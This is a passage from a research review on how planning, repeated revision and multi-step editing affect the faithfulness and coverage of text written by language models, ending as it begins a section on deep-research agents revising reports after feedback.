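| One sentence at a time | 84.8 | 64.4 | 20.8 |
| One sentence at a time, unanswerable questions removed | 85.5 | 66.6 | 24.1 |

Planning one sentence at a time produced the most faithful text of the planning methods on all three tasks. The gain was small for the web answers, which mostly reuse the wording of their sources, and large for the TV episodes. Writing the whole plan first did not help with the TV episodes, probably because a plan and summary together averaged about 600 words and the model could write only 512 tokens.

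The last row shows the benefit of a plan that a program can check. Narayan and colleagues removed questions that the source could not answer and had the model write from the rest. In another test, they limited each sentence to one question and did not check the answers. This raised the scores by about as much, to 85.7, 65.4 and 24.8, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from writing simpler sentences.

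The more faithful summaries covered less. With sentence-by-sentence planning, word overlap with the human text fell from 61.4 to 56.5 on the web answers and by about 1.5 points on the other tasks. Readers who judged informativeness and fluency, but not faithfulness, ranked the unplanned web answers best 49% of the time and those planned sentence by sentence 30%. On the TV episodes, they ranked the two about equally.

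A vague plan can make the text worse. A third version wrote only the answers, not the questions, before the summary. In its summary of a crime drama, it wrongly identified a restaurant called Jackpot's Pretzels as the killer. On the Wikipedia introductions, this version scored 52.1, below the model with no plan.

### Letting a person change the plan

The text followed these plans fairly well. Human checkers found that the sentence-by-sentence model left out 5% of the planned questions in the web answers and 12% in the TV summaries. Changing the plan should therefore usually change the text.

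Huot, Maynez and colleagues (2023) built *Text-Blueprint*, a browser tool based on this idea that lets users delete questions from the plan or add new ones. For the query "Why is the sky blue?", the model's first question and answer were wrong. An automatic filter would probably have kept them because the answer appeared in the source documents. After the user removed the pair, the new text no longer contained the error. The researchers did not measure how often such edits help or compare them with asking for a different summary.

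A plan may guide the text less as the text gets longer. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) reports that chapters followed their plans less closely as a book went on.

### Plans as a way to get different drafts

Choosing among several drafts works better if the drafts differ in content. *Generating EDU Extracts for Plan-Guided Summary Re-Ranking* (Adams, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) used plans to create these differences. One model selected 16 different sets of clause-sized fragments from a news article, and a second model wrote a summary for each set. A trained ranking model then picked one of the summaries. The baselines also produced 16 drafts and used the same ranking model, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the plans.

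On CNN/DailyMail, the plan-guided summaries scored 23.8 on ROUGE-2, compared with 23.1 for the best baseline. On *New York Times* articles, the scores were 38.6 and 36.6. On XSum, the scores were equal, perhaps because a one-sentence summary leaves little to plan. The 16 plan-guided drafts for a CNN/DailyMail article contained 13 different selections of content on average, compared with about 10 for 16 drafts from ordinary random sampling.

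The method also worked with GPT-3.5. On 1,000 articles, a single summary scored 40.8 on ROUGE-1. Choosing the best of 16 random samples raised the score to 42.5, and choosing among 16 plan-guided summaries raised it to 43.6. Most of the gain therefore came from having more drafts to choose from, and plans added about a point.

In a human check of 100 articles, the plan-guided summaries contained 44% of the facts in the human-written summaries, compared with 37% for one of the baselines. This is good evidence that plans help a system choose relevant content. Adams and colleagues deliberately did not assess faithfulness in this check.

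### Stories, where plans did not help

Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, found no considerable gain from planning. They trained Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, to summarise short stories and TV episodes. Some versions planned with questions and answers, as in Narayan and colleagues' work, and others with a list of the main events or with both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the event lists for training from the human summaries.

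Two of the researchers read five of the stories and checked the summaries claim by claim. Every version in the table except the first wrote its summary from a plan.

| Plan | Main events covered (%) | Claims the story supports (%) | Plan points that appear in the summary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 75.3 | |
| Questions and answers | 36.8 | 68.0 | 70.0 |
| Events | 43.2 | 74.1 | 91.7 |
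| Events, with questions and answers | 37.7 | 71.3 | 97.8 |
| Events, with the plan supplied by Claude | 74.2 | 84.6 | 87.8 |

The model followed its event plans closely, but this did not make the summaries more faithful because the plans contained about as much invented content as the summaries. Summaries written with a plan also covered fewer events than those written without one, partly because long plans used up the space for the summary.

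The researchers also trained versions to write plans and summaries as separate tasks, then tested them on writing summaries without a plan. These summaries covered 56% to 64% of the main events, and 74% to 78% of their claims had support. Practice at planning may therefore help a model choose content even when it doesn't write a plan, though five stories are too few to be sure.

Supplying Claude's plans raised both coverage and faithfulness. In a separate check, about 98% of the points in Claude's plans were accurate, but only 85% of the claims in the resulting summaries were. The small model tended to follow the plan and then add invented details. The experiment probably overstates what a stronger planner could achieve, because Claude wrote the training plans from human summaries and appears to have written the supplied plans the same way.

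The automatic measures of faithfulness gave conflicting results. Claude's own summaries of the stories got the best score on AlignScore and the worst on QAFactEval. When Claude's plans replaced the small model's event plans, AlignScore fell from 52.4 to 50.0, while human-judged faithfulness rose by more than 10 points.

### Why the results differ

Model size cannot explain the difference, since LongT5 and Phi-3.5-mini are about equally large. The quality of the baseline may matter more. Grenander and colleagues also tried LongT5 and got very poor summaries, and a weaker model has more room to improve.

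The studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both tested question-and-answer plans on the same collection of TV episodes. Writing the whole plan first left faithfulness almost unchanged in the 2022 study but improved all three automatic scores in the 2025 study, though the researchers suspect that very short summaries inflated at least one of them. The large gain in 2022 came from planning one sentence at a time. Grenander and colleagues tried this with event plans but dropped it because it scored poorly, and they published no figures, so they did not closely retest the strongest earlier result.

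Whether a plan helps probably also depends on the task. A web page usually states its facts directly, so a model can copy them into a plan. In a story, the model has to work out who did what, and if it confuses two characters, it will also confuse them in the plan.

In more recent work with larger models, the content of the plan seems to matter. In *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025) had models list 30 important sentences from a document and then summarise it using only those sentences. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on US government reports. SummaC measures how well the source supports each summary sentence, and the last column gives the share of individual claims that the source supports.

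| Method | SummaC | Supported claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 48.0 | 90.0 |
| Sentences chosen by an older ranking algorithm | 59.0 | 88.7 |
| Plan and summary in one output | 46.5 | 85.7 |
| Plan in one call, summary in another | 65.7 | 91.1 |

With separate calls, SummaC rose by almost 18 points, but the share of supported claims rose by only one point. The older algorithm's sentences also raised SummaC while slightly lowering the share of supported claims. Much of the SummaC gain may therefore come from wording that stays closer to the source. On meeting transcripts, however, the share of supported claims rose from 81.6% to 86.3%, while SummaC barely moved.

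When Narayan and colleagues trained one model to write the plan and another to write the summary from it, faithfulness on the web answers fell to 61.4, compared with 82.5 with no plan. They attribute the drop to the first model's poor plans. Basing a plan on source sentences is safer because the model has less opportunity to invent something.

A plan that includes no source text may even make the output less faithful to the source. Yuan and Zhang had GPT-4.1 note a document's subject, the summary's goal and style, and the important information before writing the summary. These summaries scored about 60 to 62 on AlignScore, in the low-to-middle range of the methods tested, while a plain single pass scored above average.

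### Removing the edit plan from a revision loop

These experiments all tested content plans, and there is less evidence on edit plans. PEER reproduced fewer edits without plans, but those plans were comments the editors had written about the same edits. A better test is to compare a model's edits with and without an edit plan it wrote itself.

In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested this on answers to maths and reasoning questions. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to judge an answer on one criterion at a time, give a score and a reason, suggest a specific edit, and then rewrite the answer. They also trained versions that skipped some of these steps, using the same criteria.

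| What the model writes before the new answer | Answers improved (%) |
|---|---|
| Score, reason and suggested edit | 73.5 |
| Score and reason | 61.6 |
| Score and suggested edit | 60.5 |
| Nothing | 62.4 |

Adding a suggested edit to the score and reason increased the share of improved answers by 12 percentage points. But a suggested edit without a reason was no better than rewriting directly, so the plan seems to help only when the model has also worked out what is wrong. GPT-5 both wrote the training examples and judged the improvements, which could favour the version with all three parts. That version also writes more text before its answer, and the study has no control that uses the same number of tokens in another way.

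Tests in other fields gave similar results. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding a written critique before each revision improved maths results in most settings. The smallest model improved the most, solving 12 more of 500 problems (58.0%, up from 55.6%). *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) compared loops that write programs for graphics chips with and without an explicit plan. The loops with a plan did better with every model, even when the loops without one had a summary of the feedback. Programs and maths answers are easier to check than prose, so plans in those fields may be based on more reliable feedback.

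The closest test for prose examines the choice of where to edit. In *RLDE*, a "manager" chooses which paragraph to work on and a separate editor makes the changes. Without the manager, the editor used up its allowance on paragraphs that were already fluent. The score for grammar corrections fell from 49.3 to 41.2, and the gain in readability fell from 10.1 to 6.8 points. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) also uses plans that specify where to make each edit, in research reports.

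No one appears to have published a test that removes the edit plan from a loop revising summaries or articles, keeps everything else the same, and checks the results against the source documents. Such a test would show whether writing "remove unsourced claim" makes a model more likely to find the unsourced storm in the library summary, or whether a model that can write that plan would have deleted the storm anyway.

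## What happens to a text over many rounds of editing

Researchers have found that an extra round of editing can improve a text further, leave it as it is or start to damage it, depending on the text and the task they gave the model.

### A short text settles quickly

In July 2026, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of papers from ICML, a machine learning conference, ten times each. Every round used the same prompt, which asked for a clearer and more concise abstract that kept all the claims, results and numbers. The model saw only the paper's title and the current version. The researchers measured how much each round changed the text:

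Δₜ = (edits needed to turn version t into version t + 1) / (length of the longer version)

An edit is one insertion, deletion or substitution. Version 0 is the published abstract, so Δ₀ measures the first revision.

They ran the experiment at two temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. At temperature 0, every abstract reached a point where a round left it unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts did, after an average of 4.66 rounds. The average change per round at the default temperature closely followed a curve:

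Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The first term represents editing that falls to about 40% of its previous amount each round, since e^(−0.923) is about 0.40. The second term is a floor of 0.7% that remains no matter how many rounds are run.

| Revision | t | Fading part | Floor | Predicted Δₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.0585 | 0.0070 | 0.0655 |
| Second | 1 | 0.0232 | 0.0070 | 0.0302 |
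| Third | 2 | 0.0092 | 0.0070 | 0.0162 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0.0037 | 0.0070 | 0.0107 |

Wu and colleagues count an abstract as settled when two rounds in a row each change less than 2% of the text and less than 3% of the word count. On the curve, the third revision is the first to change less than 2% of the text.

The prompt probably encouraged this, since it included instructions to leave good sentences alone and avoid needless synonyms. The researchers did not try a prompt without those instructions. A smaller set of 15 abstracts from 2020 took slightly longer to settle (3.0 rounds at temperature 0).

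A text has settled when the model reproduces it after being asked to improve it, but it can still contain a mistake, like the "four rats" that GPT-4 kept through two rounds of polishing its translation. Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, the first revision and the tenth revision of ten abstracts. It chose the tenth version every time and found the meaning intact in all of them. Its average score for conciseness rose from 3.9 to 4.2 after the first revision and to 5.0 after the tenth, so the score rose more over the later rounds than in the first, although the first changed the most text. This is weak evidence that the later rounds helped, because the test used only ten abstracts, one automatic judge and no human readers.

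Wu and colleagues' verdict on meaning needs particular caution because their judge had to compare whole rewrites. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested four other LLM judges on changes of meaning, such as "often" becoming "always", presented either as a bare edit or inside a broader rewrite. The judges wrongly approved the same change more often inside a rewrite, by 23 to 60 percentage points. One judge, DeepSeek, mentioned the shift from "often" to "always" but called it minor and approved the passage. Giving the judges a checklist cut the wrong approvals by 24 to 76 points.

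### Three passes with the same instruction

A model can also keep changing a text that is already finished. Schick and colleagues took the PEER model trained on synthetic plans and ran it three times in a row, with the same instruction each time and each output as the next input. The table gives SARI scores. The last column is for runs in which the model chose each word partly at random instead of always taking the most probable one.

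| Task | Input copied | One pass | Three passes | Three passes, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction | 26.7 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 57.4 |
| Simplification | 20.7 | 33.2 | 36.1 | 40.7 |
| Fluency, coherence and clarity | 30.5 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 35.8 |
| Neutral wording | 31.9 | 56.6 | 45.2 | 38.4 |
| Updating a text from documents | 29.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Inserting a sentence from documents | 33.6 | 35.5 | 35.2 | 32.9 |
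| Average | 28.9 | 43.6 | 43.1 | 41.1 |

Three passes scored half a point lower on average than one pass, but without the neutral wording task they would lead by 42.7 to 41.0. On that task, the share of sentences that exactly matched the reference fell from 32.7% after one pass to 12.4% after three. At least a fifth of the task's sentences therefore matched after one pass but not after three.

The likely reason is that a model can fully carry out the instruction "Remove POV". Once the slanted word is gone, the task is done, but a model that receives the instruction again tends to remove something else. Simplification has no such end point, because most sentences can be made simpler. Schick and colleagues leave the automatic search for the best procedure for each plan to future work.

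### Errors that build up

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested much longer chains. Models translated English passages into another language and back 100 times, starting each round from the latest English version. The passages were book summaries, film scripts and BBC news articles of 100 to 200 words, 150 of each. The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers compared each version with the original using overlap measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, and used FActScore, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the checker, to find the share of claims that the original supported.

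In one chain of translations through Thai, the original article reported that a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

On news articles, Llama's factual accuracy fell about four and a half times as steeply when the intermediate language was Thai as when it was French. Chains that combined several languages and models lost accuracy about as steeply as Mistral alone did through Thai. When each round passed through both French and Thai, with Llama and Mistral alternating at random, only 6.3% of claims had support after ten rounds and 4% after 100, so almost all of the loss happened in the first ten rounds.

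Rephrasing is closer to revision than translation is. In one experiment, models rephrased each of 30 news articles 100 times in succession, with instructions to keep the full meaning. The wording quickly drifted away from the original. Factual accuracy fell more steadily and was still falling after the last round. Chains that mixed models lost more accuracy than chains that used only Llama.

Lowering the temperature and using a stricter prompt both reduced losses in the translation chains, at least for Llama on 30 articles. At a temperature close to 0, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, much as GPT-5.5's abstracts settled at temperature 0. At a temperature of 1, accuracy kept falling. The stricter prompt told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail.

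In most loops that revise summaries, the model can still see the source and correct mistakes from earlier rounds. In these chains, the model saw only the latest version, so it couldn't tell that an earlier round had changed a lorry to a bus. The models were also small, and Mohamed and colleagues say that larger ones need testing.

Some evidence suggests that rewriting need not get worse with repetition. *CHASE* (2026), a study of documents that a model rewrites repeatedly to rank higher, audited 3,472 rewrites for invented claims and missing citations or quotations. The share that passed rose from 90.3% in the earliest audited round to 96.4% in the fifteenth. However, the audit compared each rewrite only with the version just before it, so small losses could add up. If 96.4% of rewrites passed in every round and failures were independent, only about 58% of documents would pass all 15 rounds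 (0.964¹⁵ ≈ 0.58).

### Large edits to long documents

In April 2026, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on the kind of editing that people delegate at work. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Writing a correct answer for every edit would have taken a great deal of work, so the researchers used pairs of edits that should cancel out. An example from accounting works as follows:

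1. The model receives a ledger and splits it into separate files by expense category.
2. In a new session, the model receives those files and merges them into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original ledger.
4. The next pair of edits starts from that result, including any errors.

Ten pairs make 20 interactions. The score after k interactions is

score(k) = similarity(original document, version after k/2 pairs)

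The researchers wrote a separate similarity program for each field. The recipe program weights ingredients at 40%, steps at 40% and tips at 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
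| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The best three models lost about 25 points on average, which the researchers describe as corrupting a quarter of the content. The score is a weighted similarity, so a 25-point loss does not mean that a quarter of the words were wrong. Results from short tests did not reliably predict results from long ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions but nearly 16 points apart after 20.

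Most of the damage came in sudden drops. Drops of at least ten points over a single pair of edits accounted for 81% of GPT-5.4's losses and 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The stronger models had these drops later and in fewer runs, but 55% of GPT-5.4's runs still had at least one. Weak models mostly deleted content. In the two Claude models, deletion explained only 22% to 27% of the loss, and the rest came from content that was still there but wrong. Readers are less likely to notice wrong content than deletions because the document doesn't get shorter.

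Further tests with OpenAI's models showed what made the losses worse:

- **Document size.** After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000.
- **Irrelevant files.** Removing the unrelated documents that normally accompanied each task raised GPT-5.4's score from 71.5 to 77.8.
- **More rounds.** GPT-5.4's score fell below 60 after 100 interactions, though it fell more slowly in the later rounds.

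Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. The models preserved ordinary prose less well than repetitive, structured documents.

The method can't show which edit in a pair caused an error, and it excludes requests such as "improve the writing style", which have no exact reverse. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and says that it does not measure overall ability, task success or user satisfaction. It adds that commercial systems can reduce such losses with checking steps and specialised tools, but gives no figures.

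Nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for newer models. Newer models would probably score higher, since OpenAI's models went from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Related problems still appear in later benchmarks. In *DocOps* (2026), agents often made edits that looked right locally but lost track of the whole document over several steps. In *WordEval* (2026), even the strongest of the eight systems tested on editing Word files scored lower when it had to combine several edits.

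### Why one text settles and another decays

A model that polishes an abstract can succeed by copying most of it, so the text can stop changing after repeated rounds. The text doesn't settle this way in DELEGATE-52, because each instruction requires the model to move or convert much of the document, and the next instruction requires a different change. Laban and colleagues tested the effect of this variety by repeating a single pair of edits ten times. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 after 20 interactions, compared with 66.9 when the edits varied, although the scores were nearly equal after the first pair. They conclude that variety in the edits causes most of the loss.

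Length also matters. An abstract is a paragraph, while the documents in DELEGATE-52 run to several thousand tokens and come with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of other material.

The studies also measure different things. Wu and colleagues compare each version with the one before, so a wrong digit would barely affect the result. Laban and colleagues compare each version with the original and give full marks only to a version that matches it, so their benchmark could not have detected an improvement. A loop that revises a short summary with access to the source is closer to the polishing task, while one that restructures a long report is closer to DELEGATE-52.

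### Rewriting everything or changing marked passages

PEER, GPT-5.5 in the abstract study, and most of the models in DELEGATE-52 wrote out the whole text again in each round, so a sentence that needed no edit stayed intact only if the model copied it correctly. Alternatively, the model can write only the replacement for a marked passage while a program copies the rest.

If a model made one accidental change per 10,000 tokens it wrote, rewriting a 4,000-token document 20 times would produce about eight accidental changes. Replacing a 100-token passage in each of the 20 rounds would produce about 0.2. Real errors are less evenly spread, as the sudden drops in DELEGATE-52 show, so damage would probably occur less regularly than this example suggests.

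In Diab's comparison of the two approaches, the model that rewrote the whole text scored 49.0 and 57.2 SARI on neutral-wording tasks at its two sizes, while the model that made local changes scored 66.5 and 68.7. Copying the input would have scored 69.1, so local editing helped on these tasks mainly by doing less harm. However, the rewriting model more often left already correct texts unchanged. Over many rounds of editing, this could matter as much as careful copying.

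Local editing tools did not help in DELEGATE-52. When Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, scores after 20 interactions were about six points lower on average than without the tools, and three points lower for GPT-5.4. The models often used the tools to write out whole files, and splitting or reordering a document leaves little text that a program can keep as it is. The researchers note that their set-up was simple, so a better system might benefit more.

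Local edits can also introduce errors. If the council extends the library repairs from ten weeks to twelve, a local edit can correct the duration but leave the old mid-May reopening date in a later sentence. In *WordInferBench* (2026), agents sometimes changed other parts of a document even when the instruction had a specific target.

One way to compare the approaches is to measure how much of a text each revision touches. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) uses a word edit rate:

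rate = (words inserted, deleted or replaced) / (words in the original) × 100%

Removing "after a storm" from the 24-word library summary gives a rate of 3/24, or 12.5%. The paper also counts the inserted or replaced passages that a person would have to approve. It excludes deletions, so a revision could drop a paragraph without raising the count. The paper warns that neither a high nor a low rate is better in itself, because a good revision may rewrite much of a document.

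### When to stop

Good evidence supports stopping once the changes become small when polishing a short text. Wu and colleagues' rule, which stops after two consecutive small changes, would usually end the loop after about four rounds and takes almost no computation. Waiting for a round that leaves the text unchanged, as PEER's definition does, is less dependable at the default temperature. Although 94% of the abstracts went through an unchanged round at some point, only 56% were unchanged in the last round. Either rule can end the loop while the text still contains an error.

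The number of rounds should also depend on the instruction. PEER's results favour one pass for an instruction that the model can complete, such as removing a biased word, and several passes for an open-ended one, such as simplifying a text. If the model writes a new plan each round, it should be able to write that no changes are needed.

A model's own suggested changes are a poor guide to when to stop editing. In SummIt, the evaluator kept generating suggestions after many of them had stopped helping. Scores the model produces as part of the editing process are no better a guide, because they can rise while human ratings stay level.

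For long documents, the evidence favours checking each new version against the original and the source documents, and going back to the previous version if the check fails. Most of the loss in DELEGATE-52 came from a few severe errors, so catching those would prevent most of the damage, but it is hard to find a checker that reliably detects them. When Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge how well documents had survived, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with those of their specialised programs on the harder cases, where the two versions were of similar length. Those programs rely on the fixed structure of ledgers and recipes, which most prose lacks. *CHASE* rejects any rewrite under half or over one and a half times the length of its source. A limit like this would catch large deletions but miss a changed figure. A checklist of facts that must survive is more promising for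 prose, given how much a checklist helped the judges in *Same Change, Different Meaning*. Researchers who study long reports use a similar measure called the break rate, which is the share of requirements a text already met that it meets less well after a revision.

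## Long articles and research reports

Most of the evidence on revision comes from texts of a paragraph or a page. PEER, for example, wrote Wikipedia introductions from three short documents that the researchers chose. A research report can run to thousands of words and cite dozens of web pages, which the writer has to find first. Revision could help more with long texts, because a writer may notice a gap only after drafting. It could also be riskier, since models in DELEGATE-52 lost more content from long documents than from short ones.

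Deep research agents use one or more language models to plan an investigation, search the web many times and write a report with citations. An agent may beat a simpler one because of better research, a better outline or better editing, so the most useful experiments change only one of these.

### STORM: researching an outline before writing

Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, built a system called STORM that does most of its repeated work before it writes any prose:

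1. A model lists related topics, and the system fetches the tables of contents of their Wikipedia articles.
2. From these, the model derives five perspectives on the subject. For an Olympic opening ceremony, an event planner would ask about transport and budget. A sixth perspective covers basic facts.
3. For each perspective, the model plays a writer who questions an expert for up to five rounds. The expert's answers come from web pages that have passed a filter for trustworthy sources.
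4. The model drafts an outline from the topic alone, then revises it using the conversations.
5. It writes each section separately, with citations, from the collected pages that best match the section's headings.
6. It deletes repetition from the joined article and adds an introduction.

The researchers tested STORM on 100 recent Wikipedia topics, using GPT-4 to write the articles. The table shows word overlap with the human-written article and an LLM judge's scores from 1 to 5.

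| System | ROUGE-1 | Organisation | Relevance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline and article from memory | 25.6 | 4.60 | 3.10 | 4.16 |
| One search, then the article | 28.5 | 4.22 | 3.05 | 4.08 |
| Outline, then a search for each section | 44.3 | 4.79 | 4.09 | 4.70 |
| STORM | 45.8 | 4.82 | 4.45 | 4.88 |
| STORM without the outline | 26.8 | 4.87 | 3.35 | 4.37 |

Removing the outline lowered STORM's ROUGE-1 score by 19 points, but it also made the model write the whole article at once instead of section by section. *FS-Researcher* (2026) found that scores also fell in another system when the writer produced the whole report at once. Some of the outline's value in STORM therefore probably comes from writing section by section.

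The clearest evidence for working in rounds comes from the research stage. In one test, the model had to write the same total number of questions all at once, without seeing any answers. Its outlines then covered fewer of the human article's headings, falling from 86.3% to 78.0% with GPT-3.5 and from 92.7% to 88.8% with GPT-4. The system also found about 40 sources per topic instead of 100.

Ten experienced Wikipedia editors compared 20 STORM articles with articles from the strongest baseline, which searched separately for each section. They preferred STORM's in 26 of 40 judgements and rated them better organised (4.00 against 3.25 out of 7). Ratings for verifiability were almost the same (3.80 against 3.85). When editors preferred the baseline, they often objected that STORM had linked facts in ways its sources did not support. Seven of the ten also found its articles emotional or slanted,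 a tone the system had picked up from web pages.

Later studies disagree about whether the plan should keep changing. *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow* (2025) compared an outline that a model updated as it read more papers with one merged from separate outlines. The updated outline scored 0.46 points higher for coverage and 0.33 higher for structure, but the comparison covered only five topics. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) describes a system that expands its outline between rounds of drafting, on the grounds that some gaps appear only during writing. In *FS-Researcher*, by contrast, an agent that browsed and wrote in the same session did worse than two agents that divided the work, apparently because it started writing before it had enough evidence.

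### Test-Time Diffusion: revising a draft after each search

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion*, describe a Google system that writes its draft at the start and revises it throughout the research. The name refers to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise from it step by step. The system only borrows the idea and needs no special training. It works as follows:

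1. A model writes a research plan, and then a first draft based mainly on what it already knows.
2. It reads the plan, the draft and all earlier questions and answers, and writes a search question aimed at a gap in the draft.
3. It searches the web and condenses the results into an answer.
4. It revises the draft, either adding new details or checking existing ones.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat up to 20 times.
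6. A final writer produces the report from the plan, the answers and the revisions.

The system used Gemini 2.5 Pro. An LLM judge compared its reports with those of OpenAI's deep research product, and the first two columns of the table give the percentage of comparisons the system won. The last column gives the percentage of correct answers on 200 hard questions that require searching.

| Version | General reports | Business reports | Short answers |
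|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a search tool | 35.0 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| Plan, repeated searches, one report | 39.4 | 24.5 | 26.8 |
| The same, with several versions of each step | 60.9 | 59.8 | 30.6 |
| The same, with a draft revised after each search | 69.1 | 74.5 | 33.9 |

The third version produces several search questions and answers at each step and merges them. On the report tasks, it also revises the plan and the final report once, using scores and criticism from automatic raters. The best settings did not revise the questions or answers, so much of the gain in that row probably came from having more versions to combine. The raters judged helpfulness and completeness, the same qualities that decided the comparisons, which could inflate the result.

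The last row is the closest to a test of repeated revision, since the third version could also search up to 20 times. Revising a draft added 8 points on general reports and 15 on business reports. Part of this gain came from better research, as the system asked more novel questions when it had a draft to guide it. Nine rounds of searching and revising beat 20 rounds of searching without a draft. Han and colleagues did not test a version that revised the draft without searching, so the effect of the edits alone is unknown.

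The scores also don't measure faithfulness, because nobody checked whether the cited pages supported the reports. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with human raters 60.8% of the time, while pairs of human raters agreed with each other 69.0% of the time.

### Editing without new research

A more recent system makes it possible to measure editing separately. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes an agent in which several planners agree on a specification, and separate researchers each investigate and write one section. A "global editor" then reads the assembled draft and decides what to change, for example which section should keep a repeated finding. "Local editors" make these changes one section at a time, using facts and citations already in the draft.

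The team removed one component at a time and scored the reports against checklists from two benchmarks. To test the system without editing, they scored the same drafts before the editors revised them.

| Version | DeepResearchBench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 48.7 | 79.1 |
| Simpler planning | 44.7 | 74.5 |
| One researcher for the whole report | 45.6 | 78.5 |
| No editing | 48.6 | 78.0 |

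Editing added 0.1 points on one benchmark and 1.1 on the other, while the fuller planning stage added 4 to 5 points on both. Checklist scores depend mostly on content, so they may not reflect much of what editing improves.

The team also gave a stronger editor source excerpts and instructions to check facts, and ran it for one, two and three rounds. After one round, both checklist scores were slightly below those of the unedited draft. After three, one had risen from 55.9 to 58.4 and the other was unchanged at about 86. An LLM judge's preference for the edited text, where 50 means no preference, was 50.4 after one round, 53.3 after two and 54.0 after three. These gains are small, the sets of questions were small, and each report was graded only once. The team did not measure whether the edits kept the citations accurate.

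Merging three planners' proposals raised the final report's score from 81.7 to 85.1, but revising the merged plan did not raise it further. The score was 84.3 after one round of criticism and revision and 84.9 after two.

### Mr Dre: asking agents to revise their reports

These systems control their own revision. In ordinary use, a person reads the report and asks for changes. Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, built a benchmark called Mr Dre to test how well agents respond. They tested five:

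- OpenAI's deep research agent, running on o4-mini;
- Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research;
- LangChain's Open Deep Research, an open framework running mainly on GPT-4.1-mini;
- Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model;
- DR Tulu, also an open model.

The 266 questions came from three sets, ResearchRubrics, Dr. Bench and ResearcherBench. Each question has a checklist averaging 13 to 26 requirements, depending on the set. For each report, a simulated user gave one of three kinds of feedback. In content feedback, the user asked for one requirement the report had missed. In format feedback, the user asked for a change in presentation, such as a glossary or more subheadings. In reflection feedback, the user only asked the agent to reflect on its report and revise it.

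An LLM judge gave each requirement a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for absent, partial or full coverage. Another check split the report into claims and compared them with the web pages they cited. The main measures are:

- **Coverage** = (sum of weight × score over all requirements) / (sum of the weights)
- **Citation faithfulness** = (claims that the cited pages support) / (claims with a citation)
- **Claim groundedness** = (claims that the cited pages support) / (all claims)
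- **Incorporation rate** = (requests fully met after revision) / (requests made)
- **Break rate** = (requirements whose score fell) / (requirements at least partly covered before)

If a report makes 40 claims, cites pages for 20 of them, and the pages support 15, its citation faithfulness is 75% and its groundedness is 37.5%.

An invented report on the Harlow Street library shows how the other measures interact. The checklist has six equally important requirements, and the user asks where readers can borrow books.

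| Requirement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Closing date | 1 | 1 |
| Reason for closing | 1 | 1 |
| Expected duration | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cost | 1 | 0 |
| Effect on staff | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Where to borrow books | 0 | 1 |

The agent met the only request, so the incorporation rate is 100%. The first version covered five requirements at least partly, and two of those got worse, so the break rate is 2/5, or 40%. Coverage fell from 4.5/6 (75%) to 4/6 (67%). The break rate counts partial and complete losses equally, so 40% does not mean that 40% of the content disappeared.

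### What the agents broke

The agents did what the user asked in more than 90% of cases in every setting except Sonar with format requests (85.5%). But each agent's break rate, averaged over the three kinds of feedback, was between 16% and 28%. The table shows the change in coverage and citation faithfulness after one revision, in percentage points, averaged over the three question sets. Chen and colleagues did not score Tongyi's citations because its training does not include them.

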